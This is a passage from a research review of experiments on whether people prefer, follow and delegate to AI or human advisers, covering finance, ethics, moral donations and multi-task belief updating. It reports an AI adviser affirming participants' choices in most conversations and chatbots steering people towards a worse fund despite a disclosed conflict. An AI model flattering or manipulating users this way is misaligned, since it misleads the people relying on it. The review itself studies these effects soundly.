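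Telling people how accurate the AI is also replaces whatever they would have assumed. Pezzo and Beckstead cite psychologist Hal Arkes's suggestion that people given no figures assume computers are less accurate than humans. The participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments apparently assumed the reverse. Both could be true, since estimating a song's chart position seems more like calculation than diagnosing an illness does, and the human alternative was a layperson for the song estimates and a trained professional for the diagnoses.

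Some evidence points to the second difference. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* summarises a study in which participants preferred human experts to AI, more strongly for health care than for finance. They were equally likely to follow an AI's recommendation in both fields, but more willing to follow a human's in health care. At least in that study, the preference for humans was stronger in health care because people had more faith in doctors, with no sign that they had less faith in medical AI. To win over patients, an AI may therefore have to beat their very high estimate of the doctor's ability, which could well be an overestimate.

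The preference for humans can disappear when people have figures for both the human and the AI and care mainly about the result, as it did in Schaap and colleagues' scenarios. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They found no sign of algorithm aversion. Participants cared about the returns and had no strong preference between the manager and the algorithm.

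### Stated preferences and behaviour in investing

When researchers ask people whose advice they would like, people usually say a human's. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), 283 people rated their preference on ten topics, from 0 for AI to 100 for a human. The average was 62.87. People leaned towards AI only on technology and software, and their preference for human advice was strongest on dating and relationships. Yet in the matchmaking experiment, which was also about dating, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. Predicting how a stranger will rate a date on a 100-point scale is a much narrower problem than one's own love life, but the contrast still suggests that a general preference may not predict what people will do with a specific piece of advice.

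Investment experiments have measured both which adviser people say they prefer and whose advice they use. Musso (2023) reports two such experiments in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, run with Andreas Kappes at City, University of London. They had 138 and 578 participants. People first rated their preference for an adviser from 0 (strongly AI) to 100 (strongly human). They then played an investment game with money at stake, for 32 rounds in the first study and 26 in the second. In each round they chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and made a final choice.

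The average preference in the first study was 56.78, slightly in favour of humans. But participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, and the weight did not differ between AI and human advisers. In the second study, which replicated these results, people's stated intention to take advice from a given source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did. Musso's explanation is that people compare sources when they state a preference but not when they take advice. A person who would rather have a human adviser may still find an AI's suggestion useful when it is the only one shown.

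The finding is limited because an average of 56.78 is less than 7 points from indifference, so most participants had little preference to act against. Those who did have a strong preference gave more weight to advice from the source they favoured. Himmelstein and Budescu found a similar gap with forecasting advice, so it isn't peculiar to this game. Attitudes can still matter. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces in which people with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled by its guidance. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people's readiness to reverse a visual judgment on the advice of a person or an algorithm was consistent with how confident participants in earlier experiments had expected each adviser to be. That expectation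 is much closer to the decision at hand than a general liking for humans or machines.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three incentivised experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. They had not anticipated how much they would like the AI's advice. The paper suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see a recommendation.

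If so, reading a sample of an AI's advice can change behaviour without any evidence of accuracy. But participants' appreciation of the AI weakened when they could watch how their investments were doing along the way, because the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. A sensible investment can lose money over a short period, so people who judge an adviser by a few outcomes will sometimes turn against a good one.

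Not every study of financial advice favours AI. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes research by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi in which 3,600 Americans responded to forecasts of the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI or both together. They favoured the human analysts, although people who knew more about AI were more responsive to its forecasts. Readers can judge a bare index forecast by little except its source, whereas a recommendation to put a given sum into a given fund can come with reasons. This would help to explain why seeing such a recommendation reassured people in the ChatGPT experiments.

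### Better-rated advice and unchanged donations

Conversely, people can think more highly of an AI adviser without acting any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The researchers truthfully told everyone who had an adviser whether it was an AI or a human. After exclusions, the experiment had 572 people, including the human advisers.

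Participants rated the AI well above human advisers on seven-point scales, with averages of 5.82 against 4.45 for rationality and 5.64 against 4.35 for trustworthiness. They also found its advice more convincing and said it changed their minds slightly more. The AI contributed far more to each conversation, at 525 words against the humans' 64.5. But average donations did not differ significantly. They were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice.

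Average donations can't show whether people who praised the AI followed its advice or ignored it. When advisers suggested a specific amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90, which Maier and colleagues offer as one explanation for the similar donations. The AI also explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who plans to give £20, hears that £20 is a thoughtful choice and gives £20 has followed the advice, but would have given the same amount by ignoring it.

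The conversation made the AI agreeable. When the researchers put the donation decision to the same model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The experiment would have been a much better test of whether higher ratings bring more influence if the AI had recommended this to participants. The sample was also too small to rule out moderate effects. The Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the AI and no advice by a factor of 2.4, which is weak evidence. The gap of nearly £5 between those groups would matter to a charity if it were real.

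AI advisers given a specific goal have changed people's behaviour more than human advisers did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the share of the bonus donated by 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and people again rated it more highly. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less effect.

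So the unchanged donations probably have more to do with what the AI said than with a general gap between people's opinions of AI and their behaviour. The fund experiment also shows why a favourable opinion is a poor safeguard. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers told participants that it belonged to a bank with an interest in the outcome. People who follow advice because it is clear and well argued will follow it whichever choice it favours. Separate research examines why people accept false answers from AI.

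### Hypothetical and real judgments

Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund proposed in 2024 that much of the conflict between findings of algorithm aversion and appreciation comes from how researchers ask the question. They suggest that people tend to express aversion when they imagine using an algorithm, and to show appreciation when they make a real judgment with its advice. The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require a new psychological mechanism. Someone imagining an AI adviser has to guess its competence, manner and motives from memory or films, and seeing real advice removes much of that guesswork.

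Several of the results above suggest that people favour human advice more when asked about it than when using it. Hypothetical ratings in *Me vs. the machine?* favoured humans, while people who used real advice in Logg and colleagues' experiments favoured algorithms. Musso found that the same participants mildly preferred humans in the questionnaire but had no preference in the game, so differences between samples cannot explain the change.

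Other results don't fit the proposal and suggest that it combines at least two distinctions: whether anything is at stake, and whether people have seen the advice when they respond. In most studies the two go together, because hypothetical questions usually come without advice and real tasks usually come with it. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* separates them. In its incentivised experiment, most people chose the human when they were free to pick an adviser, and the preference for AI appeared only among people who had a recommendation to follow. For financial advice, at least, seeing the recommendation seems to matter more than having money at stake.

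However, people sometimes prefer an algorithm even before seeing its advice. Logg and colleagues asked 52 people to choose an adviser for the weight task before seeing any advice, and 39 picked the algorithm over another participant. People in the financial experiment also made a real choice without seeing the advice, but the result was the opposite. Because both choices were real, the distinction between hypothetical and real judgments can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that a financial professional is supposed to know about investments, while an anonymous participant has no special skill at guessing weights.

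People also don't always favour AI when they receive real advice. In the experiments in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, people chose between diagnoses after hearing from human or AI advisers. The researchers presented both kinds of advice as equally valid, but people weighted them differently, apparently in favour of the humans. The researchers suggest that people may have found human advice more socially acceptable or trustworthy. Most of the evidence for algorithm appreciation comes from people revising a number alone after reading one line of text, where this kind of social pressure would be weak or absent.

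The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis based on a related distinction between bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, and decision-makers, who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decision-making, so people apparently still prefer human advice when they have to make a choice. The categories don't match Logg and Schlund's exactly, since a person can be asked to decide in an imaginary situation.

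The 2015 work is the strongest evidence against a purely methodological explanation, because participants showed aversion in actual choices with money at stake. Hypothetical questions may exaggerate people's reluctance to take advice from AI, but they did not create the reluctance people show after seeing it make errors.

People taking advice from an AI can read its suggestion before deciding whether to use it, so an initial preference for humans may fade once they have read it. People deciding whether to delegate a task don't have that opportunity. Some investors who chose the professional never learned that they would have liked ChatGPT's recommendations, and people who decline to delegate to an AI agent don't learn what it would have done. A stated preference for humans may therefore be a poor guide to how people use AI advice they receive anyway, and a better guide to whether they will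 seek it out or hand over a task.

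## Ethical advice from AI, before and after reading it

Most people say they would rather take moral advice from a human than from an AI, but many of them like the AI's advice at least as much when they read it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) found that people preferred a human adviser in 72.6% of cases before seeing any advice. Among people who had read advice from both a human and an AI, the human's advice was preferred in only 53.2% of cases. Similarly, the investors chose a professional but were happier with ChatGPT. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers also changed the question, and neither question involved giving up a decision.

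### The dilemmas and the blind pilot

The dilemmas came from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. Some letters were about infidelity, and others about smaller matters such as moving unattended gear on a beach. The researchers chose 20 dilemmas that appeared after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, so that the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. They showed GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of his style and had it answer the same letters. Matching the style made readers more likely to compare the advice rather than the prose.

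The researchers ran a pilot in late 2023 with 187 people: 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), one of whom never responded. Earlier studies had used only lay people, who might miss flaws in a moral argument. Participants did not know who had written which reply. Some rated single replies for usefulness, and their ratings of Appiah's and GPT-4's replies did not differ significantly. The others read both replies to a dilemma and picked the more useful one, choosing GPT-4's 57% of the time.

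The public picked GPT-4's reply 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%, but only the public's preference was statistically significant on its own. Just eleven experts compared the replies, so their result is compatible with a clear preference for either adviser. It does suggest that GPT-4's replies had no flaws obvious to specialists.

### The main study

The main study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. The final sample was 642 lay people, randomly assigned to three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas. One group read only the dilemmas, imagined being the letter-writer, and said whether they would prefer advice from "a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT". The other two groups read both replies and said which was more useful. One of these groups saw truthful labels showing who had written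 each reply, and the other saw no labels.

| What people saw | Participants | Preferred the human | Preferred the AI | Human's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma only | 219 | 72.6% | 27.4% | 45.2 |
| Both replies, labelled | 211 | 53.2% | 46.8% | 6.4 |
| Both replies, unlabelled | 212 | 46.3% | 53.7% | −7.4 |

The share preferring the human falls by 26.3 percentage points from the top row to the bottom row. About three quarters of that fall (19.4 points) comes between seeing only the dilemma and reading the labelled replies, and the rest (6.9 points) comes with removing the labels. The human's small lead among people who read labelled replies was not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

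However, the right benchmark for judging whether those people were averse to AI is the 46.3% of cases in which people picked Appiah's reply without knowing it was his, rather than an even split. Meincke and colleagues describe the 46.3% as a reduced level of algorithm aversion, but people can't avoid an algorithm if they don't know which reply it wrote. They found Appiah's reply more useful in those cases. By this measure, the label lowered GPT-4's share of choices by about 7 points.

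On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the labelled replies preferred the AI less often than people who had read only the dilemma. These dilemmas were less emotional (one was whether to pay admission to a Confederate historical site), and Appiah had given clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract. So seeing a sample of an AI's work can also make people prefer it less, and participants seem to have judged the replies they read rather than becoming more favorable to AI in general.

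### How much of the change came from reading

People who saw only the dilemma chose an adviser, while people who saw the replies compared two texts. Comparing texts probably favoured the AI, because people can want a human adviser for reasons unrelated to the quality of a written reply. Someone deciding whether to tell their sister about her husband's affair might find GPT-4's reply more useful and still want to talk to a person who has been through something similar.

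Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had registered a slightly different wording for people who read the replies, and they say that the shift from choosing a source to comparing content may explain part of the fall. How large a part is unknown, because no one who read the replies said which adviser they would rather have. The 19.4-point fall therefore combines the effects of reading the advice and answering a different question.

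People who saw only the dilemma may also have pictured different advisers from the ones who wrote the replies. They had to imagine what ChatGPT would write, and they probably did not imagine a reply in the style of a *New York Times* columnist. They may have pictured the "human expert" as someone they could talk to, rather than someone who wrote a few paragraphs in a newspaper. Some of the difference may therefore reflect these particular replies rather than a general correction of people's views about AI.

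Random assignment makes the groups' averages comparable, but because the groups contained different people, the results also don't show how many individuals would change their minds. A net shift of 19 points could mean that 19 people in 100 moved towards the AI and none moved away, or that 35 moved towards it and 16 moved away.

The other departure from the plan is less worrying. Because of a programming error, participants never saw the attention checks that were supposed to follow each dilemma. They only had to write the sum of 3 and 2 as a word at the start. Careless answers would have added noise, which is more likely to hide differences between groups than to create them.

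An earlier experiment avoided the change of question. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, had 1,004 Americans read and rate two recommendations about fake news, one by ChatGPT and one by a human expert. Half then learned who had written which. Everyone then chose whether to get advice from an AI or a human expert on a new subject, such as global warming, without seeing the advice first. People were more likely to choose the AI if they'd had a positive experience with its advice.

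This is more direct evidence that liking an AI's advice makes people want more of it. Participants rated the recommendations before learning who had written them, so a general fondness for AI can't easily explain the ratings. But everyone read the same two recommendations, and the researchers could not control who liked the AI's. People who like ChatGPT's writing may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they ask for advice. The recommendations also concerned policy problems, and people may be more reluctant to consult an AI about their own conduct.

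### Advice without an answer key

No one in these experiments found out whether the advice was right. People became less willing to use a forecasting model after seeing its errors, but an ethics column has no true answer to compare the replies with. When Meincke and colleagues call GPT-4's advice high quality, they mean that people found it useful. They also say they can't separate the substance of the advice from how smoothly GPT-4 expressed it.

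According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Appiah told the researchers that the result came from the AI's persuasiveness and from a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. If he is right, GPT-4's replies may have done well because they were close to what readers already thought. Such replies would be agreeable, and perhaps often sensible, but they would not help a reader whose culture is wrong about something.

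Readers may also be unable to see some faults in an AI's moral advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes tests in which language models favoured inaction more strongly than people do and had a systematic yes–no bias that people lack. Such a bias is hard to spot in a single reply, because any one recommendation to do nothing can be reasonable. It shows up only over many dilemmas, or when someone rewords the question. One of the researchers warned that people's high ratings of AI advice don't mean the advice is sound.

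*Justification optional* reports that the 1,269 people in an experiment accepted moral advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether the experimenters attributed it to a chatbot or to a human adviser. This gives some reason to doubt Meincke and colleagues' plausible suggestion that people may come to trust language models partly because the models explain their reasoning. Even if reasons don't affect whether people follow advice, they may still affect how useful people find it.

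Penn Today also concludes that the more people are exposed to AI's guidance, the more they trust it. The experiment doesn't show this, because the researchers varied whether people read the AI's advice, not how much they read, and measured preferences only once. Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told the site, though, that he had stopped reading The Ethicist because he might as well ask ChatGPT.

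### Hiding the source

The comparison between labelled and unlabelled replies avoids these wording problems because both groups read the same texts and answered the same question. Labels lowered GPT-4's share of choices from 53.7% to 46.8%, a modest but statistically significant effect. They also affected ratings. People who could see the sources rated Appiah's replies 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale. Those who couldn't see them rated GPT-4's replies 0.11 points higher, but this difference was not significant.

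Labels had a similar effect on dating advice in *Me vs. the machine?*. Participants read the same ChatGPT-written advice, but some believed another online worker had written it. Knowing the true source lowered the advice's average rating out of 7 from 5.74 to 5.41 for quality and from 5.78 to 5.02 for authenticity. Participants who knew ChatGPT had written it were also less inclined to recommend following it. Yet in a blind comparison, a separate group had rated ChatGPT's advice as better and more authentic than advice from humans.

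The effect on what people do seems to be smaller. In three other experiments by Böhm and colleagues, knowing that an AI had written the advice made people rate its author as less competent, but it did not lower their opinion of the advice itself or their intention to share it. In the two experiments on personal goals, such as quitting smoking or saving money, people were also no less willing to follow the advice.

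Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, measured behaviour and found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, while advice promoting honesty did not make them more honest. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, people behaved no differently when they knew the advice came from an AI. An AI's moral advice can therefore make people behave worse even when they know its source.

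People can also follow an AI's moral advice without trusting it much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They still tended to move their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules rather than the best overall outcome.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let users consider an AI's arguments before revealing their source, though they warn that this raises questions of manipulation. The gain in acceptance would probably be small. Removing the labels altogether shifted only about 7 in 100 choices, and those choices were about which text was more useful rather than what to do.

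### Whether a machine should make the decision

Resistance is much stronger when the machine would make the moral decision itself. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, people read about either a human or a machine making a decision and rated how acceptable this was, from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings:

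| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Good outcomes made the machines more acceptable as decision-makers, but still less acceptable than humans. Participants saw the machines as less able to think than humans and as having almost no ability to feel, and these beliefs statistically explained much of their resistance. But giving a machine an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions did not make people significantly more willing to let it decide.

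People were far more open to a machine that only advised. In one study, 100 people read about an injured child who would probably be paralysed without an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him. Asked who should decide whether to operate, 4 chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the machine. People can want a machine's advice on a moral question and still refuse to let it decide, so the popularity of GPT-4's replies is weak evidence that people would delegate such decisions to it.

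In one version of this scenario, 7% of people chose the machine when it and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, and 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. This fits the argument that a big enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh a dislike of medical AI.

But when people in another group each rated only one decision-maker, its success rate made no significant difference. They had all read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, yet their average acceptability rating was 2.63 for a machine with a 95% success rate and 2.94 for a doctor with a 75% rate. Bigman and Gray conclude that the machine's advantage has to be very obvious to matter.

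The difference may also arise because the question changed here too. People in the first version chose who should decide, while people in the second rated whether it was appropriate for a given party to do so. Someone may think that a machine shouldn't make life-and-death decisions and still choose it over a doctor who fails five times as often. If so, evidence of superior performance can lead people to choose a machine without making them think its role is legitimate. The ratings are closer to surveys about support for AI in public decisions, where people also judge whether a system should have authority over others.

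The studies were also limited to hypothetical scenarios about strangers, and Bigman and Gray did not test whether people resist machines more in moral decisions than in others. They ran the studies years before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed since.

### People with a moral decision of their own

Two experiments from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology seem to show the opposite. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a real choice between two donations. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

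Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision and never learn the outcome. Some could delegate only to an AI, and others only to another participant, whose own choice would then count. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8% and 18.3%. A follow-up ruled out reluctance to burden someone else as the explanation for the gap. Telling people that the other participant had already decided and would not have to do anything barely changed the rate of delegation to a person (11.6% against 11%), while 18.6% delegated to the AI.

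These results don't contradict Bigman and Gray, because the tasks were different. Observers who rejected the machine in the surgery scenario left the decision to a doctor, with no burden on themselves, while participants who rejected the AI in the donation experiments had to decide which children to help. The human alternative in the donation experiments was also much less attractive, since a random participant has no special claim to moral judgment. People were more willing to give up their own decision when an AI would make it, though most still kept it. No one chose between an AI and a human delegate, so the results don't show that people preferred the AI's judgment to a person's.

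Hüholt and Szech think the AI appealed to people partly because it relieved them of responsibility. People who found the decision harder delegated more often, and those who delegated felt less responsible, especially when they delegated to an AI. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%.

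People's opinions of AI also varied with their situation. Among those who could delegate to an AI, average agreement that AI can make good decisions of this kind was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers interpret this as self-serving belief, in which people persuade themselves that AI is capable so that they can delegate with a clear conscience. The effect is small, and facing a real decision might have changed people's view of AI for other reasons, such as making them more aware of how hard the choice was. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people always come to believe in an AI's ability before they become willing to delegate to it.

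Participants had no evidence that the AI was good at this task. The researchers told them nothing about how it worked or how well it performed. They had trained it to imitate participants who made the decision themselves. Yet in the first experiment, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI said they did so because they thought it would make a better decision, compared with 1 of the 27 who delegated to a person.

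## Judging AI on a new task from its record on an old one

People often decide whether to give an AI a task based on how it did a different one. Someone whose chatbot has corrected the grammar in their essays well may ask it to plan a trip, although skill at grammar is weak evidence of skill at planning. The experiments below suggest that an AI's success on one task makes people only slightly more willing to delegate another to it, while its failures can make them reluctant to use it even for tasks it does much better than they do.

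### One AI, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 American adults used the same AI for three tasks, in random order. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and for each question participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, without first seeing the AI's answer. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own if they had given one, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

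The researchers simulated the AI, scripting its answers so that it got 3 out of 10 right in grammar, 6 in travel planning and 9 with the pictures. This kept its accuracy fixed, which would have been impossible with a live language model. But it also tied each level of accuracy to one task, so nobody saw an AI that was good at grammar or bad at pictures.

The researchers used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how far people's estimates should have moved. How far they should move depends on how firmly someone holds their initial belief. To gauge this, participants said before each task what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who expected to change their mind a lot presumably held the belief loosely.

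Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. That benchmark was based on their own answers to hypothetical questions, so people moved roughly half as far as they had said they would. Some of the shortfall may be a statistical artifact, because those answers are noisy, which tends to lower the 0.52 figure. The main analysis also covers fewer than half of the trials, partly because many of the hypothetical answers failed the researchers' checks, although looser checks gave similar results (0.47 to 0.49).

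### What half an update costs

It helps to think of a belief as a tally of imaginary past answers. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 60% chance of being right, and holds this belief with the weight of ten observations, as if they had seen six right answers and four wrong ones. The AI then gets 9 of the next 10 questions right. By Bayes' rule:

new belief = (6 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 15/20 = 75%

A person who moves only half as far ends up estimating the AI's accuracy at 67.5%. If they would get 70% of the questions right themselves, they should now delegate, but they don't, because they still think they are slightly better than the AI.

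More evidence raises the half-updater's estimate of the AI's accuracy, but slowly. If the AI keeps getting nine in ten answers right, someone who follows Bayes' rule will rate it above 70% after about five answers, while the half-updater will need about 20. A half-updater who is 80% accurate would never delegate, because their estimate of the AI would rise only halfway from 60% to 90%, which is 75%. This assumes that people keep updating half as much as Bayes' rule implies, however long they watch. The experiment had only ten questions per task, so people may catch up if they see more answers.

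Slow updating can also keep people relying on a bad AI. If the AI in the example had got 3 out of 10 right, the belief should have fallen to 9/20, or 45%. The half-updater would stop at 52.5% and keep delegating yes-or-no questions that they could answer better by tossing a coin. Slow updating is therefore different from algorithm aversion, but the two could coexist. The figure of 0.52 averages people's reactions to right and wrong answers, so it could hide a faster loss of confidence after errors.

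People who believed the AI was more accurate were more likely to delegate to it. This relationship was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was modest. When someone's belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of delegating were about 20% higher, enough to raise a 50% chance of delegating to about 55%. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those with more confidence in themselves were less likely to delegate. Nobody seems to have followed the rule in the example, which is to delegate as soon as the AI looks better. At the estimated rate, the 7.5 points that the half-updater fails to move their belief would change their chance of delegating by only about 3 points.

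### How much of a good record carries over

People whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. The researchers conclude that people anchor on past impressions instead of starting afresh. But the pattern could also arise because some people are more optimistic about AI and give higher estimates throughout. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting opinion 8.4 points higher. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the carry-over nearly disappeared, though this check used just two observations per person and was biased against finding a carry-over.

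The AI's actual record is a better guide, because people were randomly assigned the tasks they had just done. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the previous task raised people's starting belief about the AI's accuracy on the next by 0.088 points, so seeing it get 9 out of 10 right instead of 3 raised that belief by about 5 points. Given the estimate for delegation, even this large a difference in accuracy would make people only 2 or 3 percentage points more likely to hand over the first question of the new task.

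The researchers treat any carry-over between tasks as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since all three tasks used the same system, and a poor result in grammar is some reason to doubt how well its makers built the rest. How much it should count depends on how strongly the AI's abilities are correlated, which participants could not know.

### Errors on an unrelated crop

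Those participants had seen none of the AI's work on the new task, so they had some reason to rely on its record on the old one. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested 611 people from the US and the UK who did see the AI's work on the new task. They played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. One crop was easy, because the researchers told participants to ignore the temperature and focus on the wind. For the other, participants had to find the pattern themselves.

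Participants first studied 20 past rounds, which showed the AI's predictions and errors for each crop, and then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In each of ten paid rounds, they made their own predictions and chose, for each crop, whether to replace their prediction with the AI's without seeing it. Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. Others had one that was just as good on one crop but made large or frequent errors on the other.

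The researchers also varied the unpredictable part of each crop's needs. For some participants it was small in every round, and for others it was zero in most rounds but occasionally large. The table shows how often people delegated a crop for which the AI's predictions were the best possible.

| Crop delegated | Unpredictable part | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
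| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% |

The AI's errors on the hard crop cut delegation of the easy crop by 11 percentage points in both versions. If people had judged the AI on each crop separately, the last two columns would match. Delegating less made participants' results worse, since the AI missed the easy crop's needs by about 3 units on average and participants missed by 8 or 9. In the version with occasional large shocks, people delegated less even though the hard-crop errors did not significantly change their confidence in the AI's easy-crop predictions or their estimates of its accuracy there. A bad record on one task can apparently make people less willing to delegate another task to an AI without changing how accurate they think it is at that other task.

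The pattern was different for the hard crop, where the fall from 78% to 73% was not significant but the rise from 71% to 82% was, which surprised the researchers. In that version, the AI was exactly right about the hard crop in most rounds and wrong by at least 10 units about the easy one in every round, so its work on the hard crop may have looked more impressive by comparison. People also had much less confidence in their own predictions for this crop, and may have been less inclined to look for reasons to keep control.

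Because both tasks were about watering crops, some participants may have formed a single opinion of the AI's skill at irrigation. The spillover might be smaller between tasks as different as medical diagnosis and driving. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites work in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use even unrelated ones.

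### Streaks from AI, humans and dice

People's inferences from a record also depend on what they think produced it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. Some participants learned that the sequences came from an AI predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, some that they came from a human making such predictions, and some that they came from dice rolls, where a roll above a hidden threshold was a success. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. As planned, the researchers dropped the fastest 5% and slowest 5% of participants, leaving 810 in the analysis.

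People expected another success much more often after a mostly successful sequence than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human and 30 for the dice. The small gap between the AI and the human was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test, so people seem to have judged the AI's and the human's records in nearly the same way.

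People seem to have reacted least to the dice results, where they had the best reason to react, though Herold and colleagues did not assess whether the reactions were correct. The dice threshold stayed fixed within each sequence, so six successes in eight rolls suggest that it was low. If all six possible thresholds were equally likely at the start, the chance of another success after that record would be about 70%. Predicting one day's movement in a share price is close to guessing, so eight outcomes are weak evidence of skill. People may have been too quick to credit the forecasts to skill and to dismiss the dice results as pure luck.

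The researchers compared sequences with the same number of successes in reverse order, so that a run of successes came early in one and late in the other. With dice, a late run made people about 13 percentage points less likely to expect another success, consistent with the gambler's fallacy that a failure is due after a run of successes. With AI and human forecasters, the order made almost no difference on average. There was no sign of the opposite error, the hot-hand belief that a forecaster who has just been right several times is more likely to be right again. A recent run of successes may therefore improve an AI's reputation by little more than its contribution to the total.

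At the end of the study by Herold and colleagues, participants chose whether an AI or a human would supply one last sequence for them to bet on. The AI was chosen by about 82% of those who had watched dice, the same share of those who had watched a human, and only about 57% of those who had watched an AI. These figures combine the groups that received good and bad feedback on their own guesses. Every group had seen a mediocre record, with as many failures as successes, but only the AI's record seems to have changed people's choices. This resembles the loss of interest in the 2015 forecasting model after people saw it make errors. It is weaker evidence about ceding control, because participants were choosing whose sequence to bet on, not handing over a decision.

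### Delegating blind and checking an answer

In all these experiments, people who delegated did so without seeing the AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) compared how the same people delegated in this way and how they adopted AI answers they had already seen. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. The players knew the systems only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had to learn from experience what each could do.

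In one part of each game, any team member, including the AIs, could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could cost it points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted meant delegating to it without knowing what it would say. In one game, an AI interrupted the beginning of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

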